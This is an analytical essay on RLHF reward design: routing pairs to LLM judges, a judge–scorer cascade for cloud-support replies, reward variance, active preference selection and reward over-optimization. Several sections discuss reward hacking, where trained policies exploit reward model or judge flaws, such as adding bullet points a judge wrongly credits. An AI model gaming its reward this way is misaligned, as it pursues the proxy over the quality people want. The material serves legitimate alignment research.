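A judge smaller than R1 also had a big lead over the reward model on the hardest pairs. Xu and colleagues report in their conference poster that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 74.4% accuracy on RM-Bench's hard subset, compared with 78.9% for R1. The Skywork reward model of about the same size as Qwen3-8B scored 46.6%.

### The same comparison at equal time

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing routers at equal numbers of calls favors uncertainty-based routing. On RewardBench, uncertainty-based routing is still more accurate than random routing when both take the same time. With uncertainty-based routing, the judge evaluated 24.1% of the pairs in 540 seconds, and accuracy reached 90.6%. With random routing, it evaluated 42.5% in 541 seconds, and accuracy reached 89.1%.

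On RM-Bench, uncertainty-based routing's lead over random routing shrinks from 4.8 points at equal calls to about 2.2 points at equal time. Random routing took 2,615 seconds to reach 77.1%. Uncertainty-based routing reached 76.6% in 2,200 seconds and 81.9% in 3,007, so interpolation gives about 79.3% at 2,615 seconds. The timings also look noisy, and the researchers report only one for each setting. On RewardBench, raising the budget from 24.1% to 42.5% of the pairs added 551 calls to uncertainty-based routing but only 69 seconds, although the service accepted just 200 requests a minute.

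### The trained policies

For the second test, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO, using each router at three budgets. They evaluated the policies on three benchmarks of open-ended questions, where language models grade the answers. Arena-Hard measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers the policy's answer to one from an early version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2.0 makes a similar comparison with GPT-4 Turbo and also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the grader's preference for longer answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo grades answers from 1 to 10.

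| Policy | Judge calls | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 24.5 | 22.31 | 23.63 | 7.47 |
| No judge | 0 | 28.1 | 25.40 | 27.35 | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty | 7,668 (6.6%) | 28.9 | 26.28 | 28.97 | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty | 10,522 (9.0%) | 28.9 | 26.34 | 28.53 | 7.63 |
| Uncertainty | 21,363 (18.3%) | 29.8 | 26.45 | 28.91 | 7.71 |
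| Random | 7,523 (6.4%) | 26.5 | 25.70 | 28.55 | 7.71 |
| Random | 10,854 (9.3%) | 27.7 | 25.14 | 28.29 | 7.41 |
| Random | 20,474 (17.5%) | 28.5 | 25.98 | 28.51 | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from RLHF with the preference model alone, which added 3.6 points on Arena-Hard and 3.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. At the largest budget, the judge added another 1.7 and 1.05 points, respectively. The trained policies' answers were shorter on average than the original model's, so the gains did not come from writing more.

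On AlpacaEval, the first 7,668 calls raised the length-controlled score by 0.88 points, and the next 13,695 raised it by only 0.17. Those additional calls would cost about \$700 at Fable's prices. On Arena-Hard, the same two sets of calls raised the score by 0.8 and 0.9 points. These differences are too small for either pattern to be reliable.

The paper gives confidence intervals only for Arena-Hard, from 27.6 to 31.7 for the best policy and from 26.2 to 29.7 for the policy trained without a judge. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 1.7-point difference is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The 3.6-point gain from RLHF without a judge is about three standard errors.

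These intervals also cover only uncertainty from the evaluation. Training the same policy again with a different random seed could change its score, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. They ran AlpacaEval three times and averaged the results, but every run tested the same trained policy.

The pattern across budgets is more convincing than any single difference. Uncertainty-based routing beat random routing at all three budgets on Arena-Hard, by an average of 1.6 points, and on both AlpacaEval measures. On MT-Bench, it did better at two of the three budgets. The benchmarks grade the same policies, so their results are not independent.

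Some policies trained with random routing scored below the policy trained without any judge. At the two smaller budgets, they scored 26.5% and 27.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.1% without a judge. At the two larger budgets, they scored lower on MT-Bench. The simplest explanation is noise, since accurate verdicts on random pairs should have made the labels slightly better.

Another possibility is that isolated verdicts distort the advantages. In the poster, Xu and colleagues plot the preference model's differences over a range of about −2 to 2, so a verdict worth 2 counts as much as one of the model's strongest preferences. When the router sends 6.4% of pairs at random, about a third of the groups of four rollouts contain a judged pair, usually only one. That verdict outweighs the group's five softer labels. Uncertain pairs may instead cluster in the same groups, because an unfamiliar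 prompt can affect all six pairs, so the labels in such a group would be on the same scale.

Xu and colleagues also did not train a policy with R1 judging every pair, which would have shown how much a perfect router could gain and whether 18% of the calls captured most of that gain. Without that run, the small improvement could mean either that the router already captured most of what R1 could offer or that many more calls would have helped.

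They also didn't measure label accuracy on the policy's own rollouts, but the benchmark results suggest a rough range. Interpolating to a share of 18.3% gives a gain of about 3 points on RewardBench and 6 on RM-Bench. The lower figure is probably closer for training, because most training prompts were ordinary instructions. If so, the labels were only slightly better, and a small improvement in the policy is unsurprising.

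### A cascade for technical support

In *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a judge much more heavily and tested the result on real work. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to draft replies for Alibaba's cloud support, where engineers decide whether to use them. The reward measures how well a draft agrees with an expert's reply, so the judge has a reference answer, which Xu and colleagues' judge did not.

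A small scorer, also with 4 billion parameters, gives each draft a score $S_R$ between 0 and 1 without written reasoning. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons first and takes about ten times as long. Its score $S_J$ is the probability it assigns to "consistent" plus half the probability it assigns to "partially consistent". The reward combines them as follows:

$$R=\begin{cases}0.05\,S_R+0.95\,S_J & \text{if } S_R<0.6\\ S_R & \text{if } 0.6\le S_R\le 0.9\\ 0.72\,S_R+0.28\,S_J & \text{if } S_R>0.9.\end{cases}$$

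Before training, the researchers chose the interval's position and the two weights to best match how a group of four language models ranked drafts. They fixed the interval's width in advance, so the data did not determine how often the agent's training would skip the judge.

The rule uses the scorer's output in the middle of its range, where this scorer was well calibrated, and calls the judge at both ends. A score near 0 or 1 can be wrong even if it signals high confidence.

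In an example from Ma and colleagues, a customer asks about a migration event without saying which server it affects, so the right reply is to ask for the server's ID. The lightweight scorer gave 0.94 to a confident answer that didn't ask and 0.88 to the right reply. The judge gave the confident answer only 0.30, but it scored an elaborate explanation above the right reply, 0.82 to 0.60. The combined reward ranked the right reply highest at 0.88, followed by the elaborate explanation at 0.80 and the confident answer at 0.76.

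The rule also makes the reward jump at the ends of the interval. If the judge's score is 0.30, a draft that the reward model rates at 0.90 gets a reward of 0.90, while one rated at 0.91 gets 0.74. Two nearly identical drafts can therefore receive very different advantages. Changing the weights gradually would avoid this but require more judge calls.

Skipping the judge on about 32% of the drafts reduced reward computation by 24%, from 170 to 129 GPU-hours. This is close to the expected saving of 22%. If scoring a draft takes a tenth as much compute as judging it, then scoring every draft and judging 68% of them takes 78% of the compute needed to judge them all.

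The researchers measured quality in two ways. Four language models compared each reply with a set of valid references, which gave a consistency score between 0 and 1. The researchers also measured the share of replies that engineers accepted in a blinded test on 1,000 past support tickets.

| Reward during training | Consistency score | Replies adopted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.337 | 35.5 |
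| Cheap scorer | 0.389 | 44.8 |
| Judge | 0.413 | 44.5 |
| Cascade | 0.429 | 46.0 |
| Cascade with several references per prompt | 0.441 | 46.6 |

The cascade had a better consistency score than the judge alone (significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test) and cost less. The cheap scorer and the judge tend to make different errors, as in the migration example, so combining them can cancel some of them. But four language models also produced the scores used to fit the cascade, which may give it a small advantage on this measure.

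The engineers' decisions are a more independent check, and they show smaller differences. The cascade led the judge by 1.5 percentage points, or about 15 tickets in 1,000. Ma and colleagues report significance tests only for the version trained with several references, which beat the judge (p = 0.042) and the cheap scorer (p = 0.030). That version also had better training data, so these tests don't isolate the effect of the cascade.

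Using the judge alone did not improve the adoption rate. Engineers adopted 44.5% of replies from the policy trained with the judge and 44.8% from the policy trained with the lightweight scorer, although the judge's policy had a higher consistency score. Reinforcement learning with either reward raised the adoption rate by about nine percentage points, so the choice of reward mattered much less than the training.

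The consistency score improved more reliably. When the researchers repeated the training with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, both models scored 0.040 to 0.045 higher with the cascade than with the reward model alone, about the same gain as on the original model. They did not train these two models with the judge alone.

They also compared the cascade with RACER, the learned router described earlier, on the data with several references per prompt:

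| Method | Consistency score | Drafts judged | Reward computation (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 0.421 | 75.1% | 135 |
| Cascade | 0.441 | 68.0% | 129 |

The cascade was better and slightly cheaper, but it usually mixes the two scores, while RACER is designed to choose one source for each case. The cascade's advantage could therefore come from the mixing instead of from better choices about when to call the judge. The paper also doesn't test sending a random 68% of drafts to the judge, so it is unclear how much the fitted interval matters.

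### Why better labels may not produce a better policy

The cloud support results show that label quality and policy quality can be only loosely connected. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with those of the four reference models, against 0.33 for the cheap scorer, yet engineers did not adopt more of the resulting policy's replies. The cascade's correlation was almost identical to the judge's, but the cascade trained a policy with a higher consistency score.

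One reason, noted earlier, is that training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this spread with the reward variance, which for two responses $y$ and $y'$ sampled from the policy is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)^2\right].$$

The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\operatorname{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. Cutting the reward variance to an eighth therefore doubles this lower bound. The bound holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

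To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true ones. Some of the reward models were trained on the policy's own responses and others on responses from a public dataset. One was artificial and kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table shows five of the seven reward functions, all normalized to the same scale.

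| Reward function | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on dataset responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Combining variance and accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial model and does not mean accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, policies trained with the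 learned reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate. Training with it increased the reward it assigned more than training with the other models increased theirs, but did not produce the best policy.

Greater variance in the rewards is unlikely, on its own, to explain the results of uncertainty-based routing in Xu and colleagues' runs. The judge's verdicts, worth ±2, probably increased that variance, which could speed up training even if the verdicts were no more accurate than the preference model. But the random control used about as many verdicts of the same size, and its policies generally did worse.

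Errors also differ in how much they matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed a simplified policy in which each response $y$ has its own adjustable score, or logit. Training changes that logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,A(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $A(y)$ is its advantage. An error on a very unlikely response has almost no effect, since $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. An error on a poor response usually does little harm if its score stays below the average, because training still makes that response less likely.

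Some reward model errors even help the policy improve. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of the first two are 1.62 and 1.42. Each response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. Because the mediocre response's logit grows more than 17 times as fast, the policy can get stuck on that response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gave it a very low score, the policy would find the excellent response sooner.

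A judge that corrected this error would improve the label but slow training. This is probably uncommon in RLHF, where what the policy learns from one response mostly carries over to similar ones and a mediocre answer can be a step toward a better one. A call is likely to matter most when it lowers the score of a bad response that the reward model had rated above average. Correcting the order of two poor responses improves accuracy just as much but may hardly affect the policy.

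Shang and colleagues also trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts. When they stopped counting errors in which every worse response scored below the policy's average, accuracy usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations remained below 0.4.

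A reward model's accuracy better predicts the trained policy's results when the accuracy test resembles the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO. Accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness, the skill the researchers wanted to improve, explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark.

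How well a reward model works in training also depends on the policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that accuracy on their benchmark predicted performance well in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses, but less reliably in reinforcement learning. Policies could do much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, even if it had a high benchmark score. Xu and colleagues built their preference model and their policy from the same Llama model, so the policy they trained without a judge may have been an unusually strong baseline.

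These experiments mostly concern reward models that return a single score. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with judges that write out their reasoning. They compared two open-weight judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with each judge's rewards. The rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

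The judges differed in how often they reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. A judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic answer but explain the choice by its bullet points. The policy can then raise its reward by adding bullet points, without making its answers better. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

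Across all the judges used for training, label accuracy correlated with the policy's final performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts with both the right label and the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The size of this gap depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Label accuracy was thus fairly informative for most of the judges, but it did not predict RRM-32B's failure.

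A team can check for this before training by having a stronger model read the judge's reasoning on a few hundred of the policy's rollouts. Xu and colleagues' program uses only R1's final label, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often R1 was right for reasons that would also hold for the responses a policy writes later in training.

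## Should the judge's verdicts also retrain the reward model?

In Xu and colleagues' training runs, each verdict from the judge set the label of one pair in one update, and the program never used it again. At the largest budget, the judge gave 21,363 verdicts, about three times the 6,766 human comparisons that had trained the preference model. Adding these verdicts to the preference model's training data could also have improved the labels of later pairs.

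Even a small improvement from retraining could correct as many labels as the verdicts do. After ten batches at that budget, the program would have about 2,760 verdicts. If the judge is 16 points more accurate than the preference model on these pairs, as the RewardBench results suggest, those verdicts would correct about 440 labels. The remaining 66 batches contain about 83,000 pairs that the judge will not evaluate. If retraining raised accuracy on those pairs by about half a point, it would correct about 440 more labels without further calls.

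Whether a verdict can improve later scores depends on how often similar responses recur. Xu and colleagues' run used each prompt once, so no judged pair came back, and a verdict could help later only if the preference model learned something general from it. A verdict against a padded answer might lower the scores of padded answers to thousands of other prompts, but one that depends on the date of a single treaty probably helps with no other prompt in the run. The policy also changes, so the program has to retrain the preference model while the policy still produces the kind of text that the judge assessed.

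Retraining also spreads the judge's biases. If the judge favors a confident tone, replacing 18% of the labels brings that bias into 18% of the pairs. A reward model that learns this bias also applies it to the other 82%.

### Keeping pace with the policy

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several retraining schedules at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated the human raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The offline version collects every comparison from the initial policy, fits the reward model once and then trains the policy. The periodic version collects new comparisons from the latest policy every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and retrains both models from their starting points. The online version makes a small update to both models after every 64 labels.

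The most efficient version also chooses which pairs of responses to have labeled. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and 100 small output heads on a shared network each predict the winner of every possible pair. The program requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched offline training with 200,000. Frequent updates and the choice of pairs each contributed a large part of the gain.

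In this design, the policy never learns from a label directly. The reward model first trains on the 64 new labels, and the policy update then uses its prediction $p$:

$$\left(p(y \succ y' \mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The program applies this update, with a penalty for moving too fast, to four ordered pairs for each labeled prompt, then does the same for 64 fresh prompts without labels. Each label therefore supports updates on eight ordered pairs. Updating the policy on the labels without a reward model worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online version. This is good evidence for storing verdicts in a reward model, though the labels came from a simulated rater rather than a reasoning judge.

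The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents a collapse that the researchers saw in earlier online methods, where the policy improved for a while and then deteriorated. It makes the signals for a pair in its two orders add up to $2\epsilon$ instead of zero, which slightly pushes the policy toward the responses it already writes.

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels could match a billion labels used offline, a thousandfold reduction. They got this figure by extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment, so it is much less certain than the tenfold reduction they measured. The same simulator supplied the labels and graded the policies, so some of the improvement could reflect the simulator's quirks.

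### Asking only when an ensemble disagrees

Two related methods mix labels from an outside source, which both call the oracle, with labels from the reward model itself. Both treat the oracle's answers as correct. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEA, which sends a fixed share of prompts, chosen at random, to the oracle and has an ensemble of reward models label the rest. On a summarization task, SEA needed a fifth to a half as many oracle labels as a method that compared two random responses to every prompt. The oracle was usually a reward model. In one experiment it was GPT-4o-mini, which made the learning curves noisier, but SEA still did best.

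*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) replaces SEA's random choice with a measure of disagreement. In each batch, the policy writes 20 rollouts for each of 128 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small output heads on one shared encoder scores them, and each head votes for the rollout it scores highest. The disagreement on a prompt is the vote entropy,

$$VE(x)=-\sum_j \hat p_j\log\hat p_j,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of heads that vote for rollout $j$. A unanimous vote gives 0, a split of 17 to 3 gives 0.42, and an even split between two rollouts gives 0.69. In a check of 92 batches, the median was about 0.41, and at least a tenth of the prompts typically had a unanimous vote.

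The program then has to decide how much disagreement justifies a query. It uses Otsu's method, a technique from image processing, which sorts the scores and splits them where

$$w_0w_1(u_0-u_1)^2$$

is largest. Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts on each side of the split, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average scores. With five prompts that score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the best split falls between 0.2 and 0.8, so the last two prompts go to the oracle. The method adapts to each batch but has no budget. In the main experiments, it selected between 19% and 66% of a batch.

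For a disputed prompt, the program picks one head at random and takes the rollout that head scores highest. It pairs this with the rollout whose score difference from the first varies most across the heads, and the oracle chooses the better of the two. For the other prompts, the program finds the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as the label. The policy trains on both kinds of pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other without computing a reward. For the first eight batches, the program sends every prompt to the oracle, because disagreement among untrained heads is not very informative.

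The ensemble itself trains only on the oracle's labels. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the margin $g$ between two responses in proportion to

$$\text{label}-\sigma(g).$$

Suppose the ensemble gives response A a 90% chance of being better. If it trained on its own prediction of 0.9, the label would equal the prediction and it would learn nothing. If the program rounded the label to 1, training would make the ensemble more confident in A whether or not A was better. The heads would also all learn from the same label, so they would disagree less, and the program would stop sending similar prompts to the oracle, which could have caught a mistake.

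Such mistakes are common. When Singhal and colleagues had the oracle check 6,381 of the ensemble's labels, it agreed with only 76.4% of them, even though the program had chosen pairs on which the ensemble was confident. The wrong labels still affect the policy, but the ensemble doesn't learn from them. The researchers did not try training the ensemble on its own labels, so they have not measured how much harm that would do.

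### What AERO saved

The table compares AERO with SEA and with online DPO, which queries the oracle on one random pair per prompt. It shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent, with the number of oracle queries in parentheses.

| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.71 | 40.47 (38,400) | 44.36 (27,300) | 44.39 (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.14 | 12.85 (64,000) | 14.23 (45,300) | 15.32 (31,500) |
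| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.06 | 8.81 (64,000) | 11.54 (45,300) | 11.71 (27,300) |

On Llama-3-8B, AERO matched SEA with a third fewer queries and beat online DPO with less than half as many, but that result comes from a single random seed. For the smaller models, the SEA and AERO scores are averages over three seeds, and AERO's lead over SEA is larger than the likely error only on Qwen. So AERO mostly reduced the number of queries and did not clearly produce better policies. The large gains on AlpacaEval did not appear on Arena-Hard, where, with a correction for length and formatting, the 8B policy trained with AERO scored 17.2%, compared with 17.7% for online DPO and 17.0% before training.

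A control with random routing shows that vote entropy selects useful prompts. On Llama-3.2-1B, Singhal and colleagues sent the same average share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. Averaged over three seeds, AERO had a higher win rate against the initial policy than this control did at every number of queries they compared.

However, Otsu's method seems to select too many prompts. In a test with one seed, sending only the most disputed 15% of prompts reached a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 queries. AERO reached 63.8% to 64.6% with about 27,000. The oracle also graded these responses, so an independent evaluator might find a different pattern. Still, a team that pays for each query should try sending a small fixed share of prompts first.

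The oracle in all of these experiments was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that scored below chance on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. It is a fixed reward model, not a language model judge. Another reward model is probably easier for a small ensemble to imitate than a judge that redoes a calculation before each verdict.

The choice of oracle also affects whether AERO saves money. Over three runs with the 1B model, AERO made 110,200 fewer queries than online DPO but used about 93 more GPU-hours, mainly because it generated 20 rollouts per prompt instead of two. At \$2 per GPU-hour, the extra computing costs about \$186. By the earlier estimates, the skipped queries would have cost about \$5,700 with Fable, \$650 with V4 Pro, or \$11 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. AERO would therefore save money with an expensive judge, but its developers have not tested it with one.

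Their experiments also do not include a version with a frozen ensemble, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from retraining on the oracle's labels and how much from choosing good pairs.

### Correcting an existing reward model

AERO and SEA start with untrained output heads, but most teams that add a judge already have a reward model. A few thousand verdicts may be too few to train a new one and still enough to fix the old one's worst errors. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the existing reward and learn a correction $g$ that they add to it:

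$$\hat r = r_{\text{old}}+g.$$

The correction starts at zero and trains on preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus two penalties. The first discourages any correction to either item when the old reward already ranks the pair correctly. The second applies when the old reward ranks the pair wrongly and penalizes corrections to the preferred item only, so the easiest fix is to lower the other item's score.

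For example, suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to a padded answer and 0.9 to a better short one. Ordinary training could fix the order by raising the short answer's score to 1.5. The padded answer would still score 1.2 and might get a positive advantage if the other rollouts scored lower. The penalty favors lowering the padded answer's score instead. This targets the errors that Shang and colleagues found most harmful, which place a bad response above the policy's average.

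Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on four control problems, including insulin dosing and highway traffic, using simulated preferences. After two rounds of correction, the method did better than all the alternatives on three problems and matched the best one on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction with the ordinary loss. When they removed the two penalties from their method, its results became worse and less stable.

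Part of the advantage came from the choice of comparisons. Each round compares the newest policy's behavior with that of a fixed reference policy, which helps reveal what the new policy has learned to exploit. In RLHF, the judge could compare new rollouts with responses from the frozen reference model in the same way. However, these experiments did not involve language models, and correcting a reward model's scores for text may take many more preferences.

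### Are near ties worth asking about?

If the judge's verdicts are also used to retrain the reward model, the program should choose the pairs the model will learn most from. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near ties are especially informative, but AERO drops ambiguous pairs by design.

The case for near ties rests on Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines a model's parameters. Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. For labeled pairs $i$, the information about the weights is

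$$\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_id_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first response wins and $d_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features. With many labels, the inverse of this matrix gives the variance of the estimated weights. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 at even odds, 0.105 when the quality gap is 2 and 0.018 when it is 4. When the outcome is nearly certain, observing it adds little. The uncertainty score that Xu and colleagues use for routing has the same factor, so adding a verdict to the training data would also lower the uncertainty of similar pairs.

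The other factor, $d_id_i^\top$, is just as important, because two almost identical rollouts may be a near tie, but their features differ so little that a verdict on them gives the model almost no information. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) therefore select batches that maximize the determinant of $\mathcal I$, which favors near ties between responses that differ in many ways. In tests with two datasets and three language models, this worked better than choosing the pairs closest to even odds. The method also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining than with large batches.

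Zhao and Jun use a rule that looks for rankings that are still in doubt. Their program selects the pair with the largest value of

$$D-|\hat g|,$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated difference in reward and $D$ is the margin of error. A pair with $\hat g=3$ and $D=2$ scores −1, because even the lowest plausible difference favors the same response. A pair with $\hat g=0.2$ and $D=1$ scores 0.8 and is worth a query, although its margin of error is smaller. Simply choosing the smallest $|\hat g|$ did much worse in their synthetic test. It spent most of its labels on close pairs that all differed in the same way, and learned little about the rest.

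AERO's filter conflicts with this less than it seems to. It computes the entropy of each head's prediction for a pair and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6, the entropy of a 29% or 71% prediction. Suppose half the heads give a response a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%. The ensemble's average is 50%, but each head is confident, so the mean entropy is 0.20 and the pair stays. If every head predicts 50%, the mean entropy is 0.69 and the filter removes the pair. AERO thus keeps near ties caused by disagreement among the heads, which more labels could resolve.

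The remaining conflict concerns pairs that every head scores as even. These can still help fit a reward model, because it averages over many labels. If raters split evenly on them, the opposing labels cancel and the model learns that the difference is close to zero. The policy update lacks this protection, because AERO also feeds each oracle label into DPO, which treats it as a win and pushes the policy toward one of two equally good responses. A program could therefore train the reward model on near ties but leave them out of the policy update. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO for noisy data, similarly weakens the update when a pair is probably a tie.

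AERO's results are not enough to show how useful close pairs are. Its filter removed only about 5.5% of the training pairs and helped slightly. Its oracle was also deterministic, so a close pair would have received the same label every time.

Real labels are noisier, and the type of noise matters. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for random disagreement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated that kind of noise, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance still followed the same trend as with perfect labels, although the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

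A judge can add noise of its own. Suppose it decides a share $s$ of its verdicts by position alone, and the program shows the responses in random order. The first response then wins with probability $q=s/2+(1-s)p$, and the information in one verdict about the difference in quality falls from $p(1-p)$ to

$$\frac{(1-s)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

| True difference in quality | No position bias | Position decides 25% of all verdicts | Position decides 80%, 5% and 0% |
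|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.018 |

If position bias affects all pairs equally, near ties remain the best pairs to ask about, and their advantage grows. If it mainly affects close pairs, as in the last column, a near tie gives about an eighth as much information as a pair with a difference of 2. The last column is probably closer to how judges behave, since position matters most when little else separates the responses. Human labels have a similar problem. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, and reward models tend to memorize the resulting errors.

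When a team tests its judge for position bias before training, it can also group the test pairs by how far apart the reward model scores the two responses. If the judge usually picks the same response in both orders on close pairs, those pairs are good candidates for retraining the reward model. If its verdict on them usually changes with the order, the calls are better used on pairs with a moderate difference.

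The judge should also be able to declare a tie, as Xu and colleagues' prompt allows. A tie can train the reward model with a target of one half, which gives the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-g).$$

This loss is smallest when $g=0$, so training on the verdict pushes the reward model to score the two responses equally. That helps when the model had scored one of them much higher because of its length or formatting.

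## Does a stronger judge prevent reward hacking?

In published experiments, a stronger judge usually delays reward hacking without preventing it. With enough training, the policy tends to find responses that the judge overrates. If the judge evaluates only some of the comparisons, the policy can also exploit the reward model's errors on the rest.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and a policy then trained against each of them. The small model's score kept rising during training, while the true score rose and then fell. This is over-optimization,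 and the true score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $d$ measures the policy's distance from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors eat into it. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The peak lies where the derivative is zero:

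$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}\quad\text{and}\quad R(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

At $k$ times the peak distance, the remaining share of the best gain is $k(1-\ln k)$, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The policy has lost 39% of the gain at twice the peak distance and all of it at 2.7 times. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that takes twice as many steps as it needed to reach the peak would therefore lose more than a third of its improvement.

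Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. If $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 1/3 to 1/4 doubles the maximum true reward, from 2.5 to 5.0. The true reward then peaks at a KL divergence of 403 instead of 55, but it still falls after the peak.

Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each increase in the score then brings a real increase of

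$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

times its size. With equal variances, half of every gain is real, and the true reward never falls. The decline therefore points to errors of another kind, such as a flaw that the policy can repeat in every response. A judge that is more accurate on average may remove much of the noise and still accept such a flaw.

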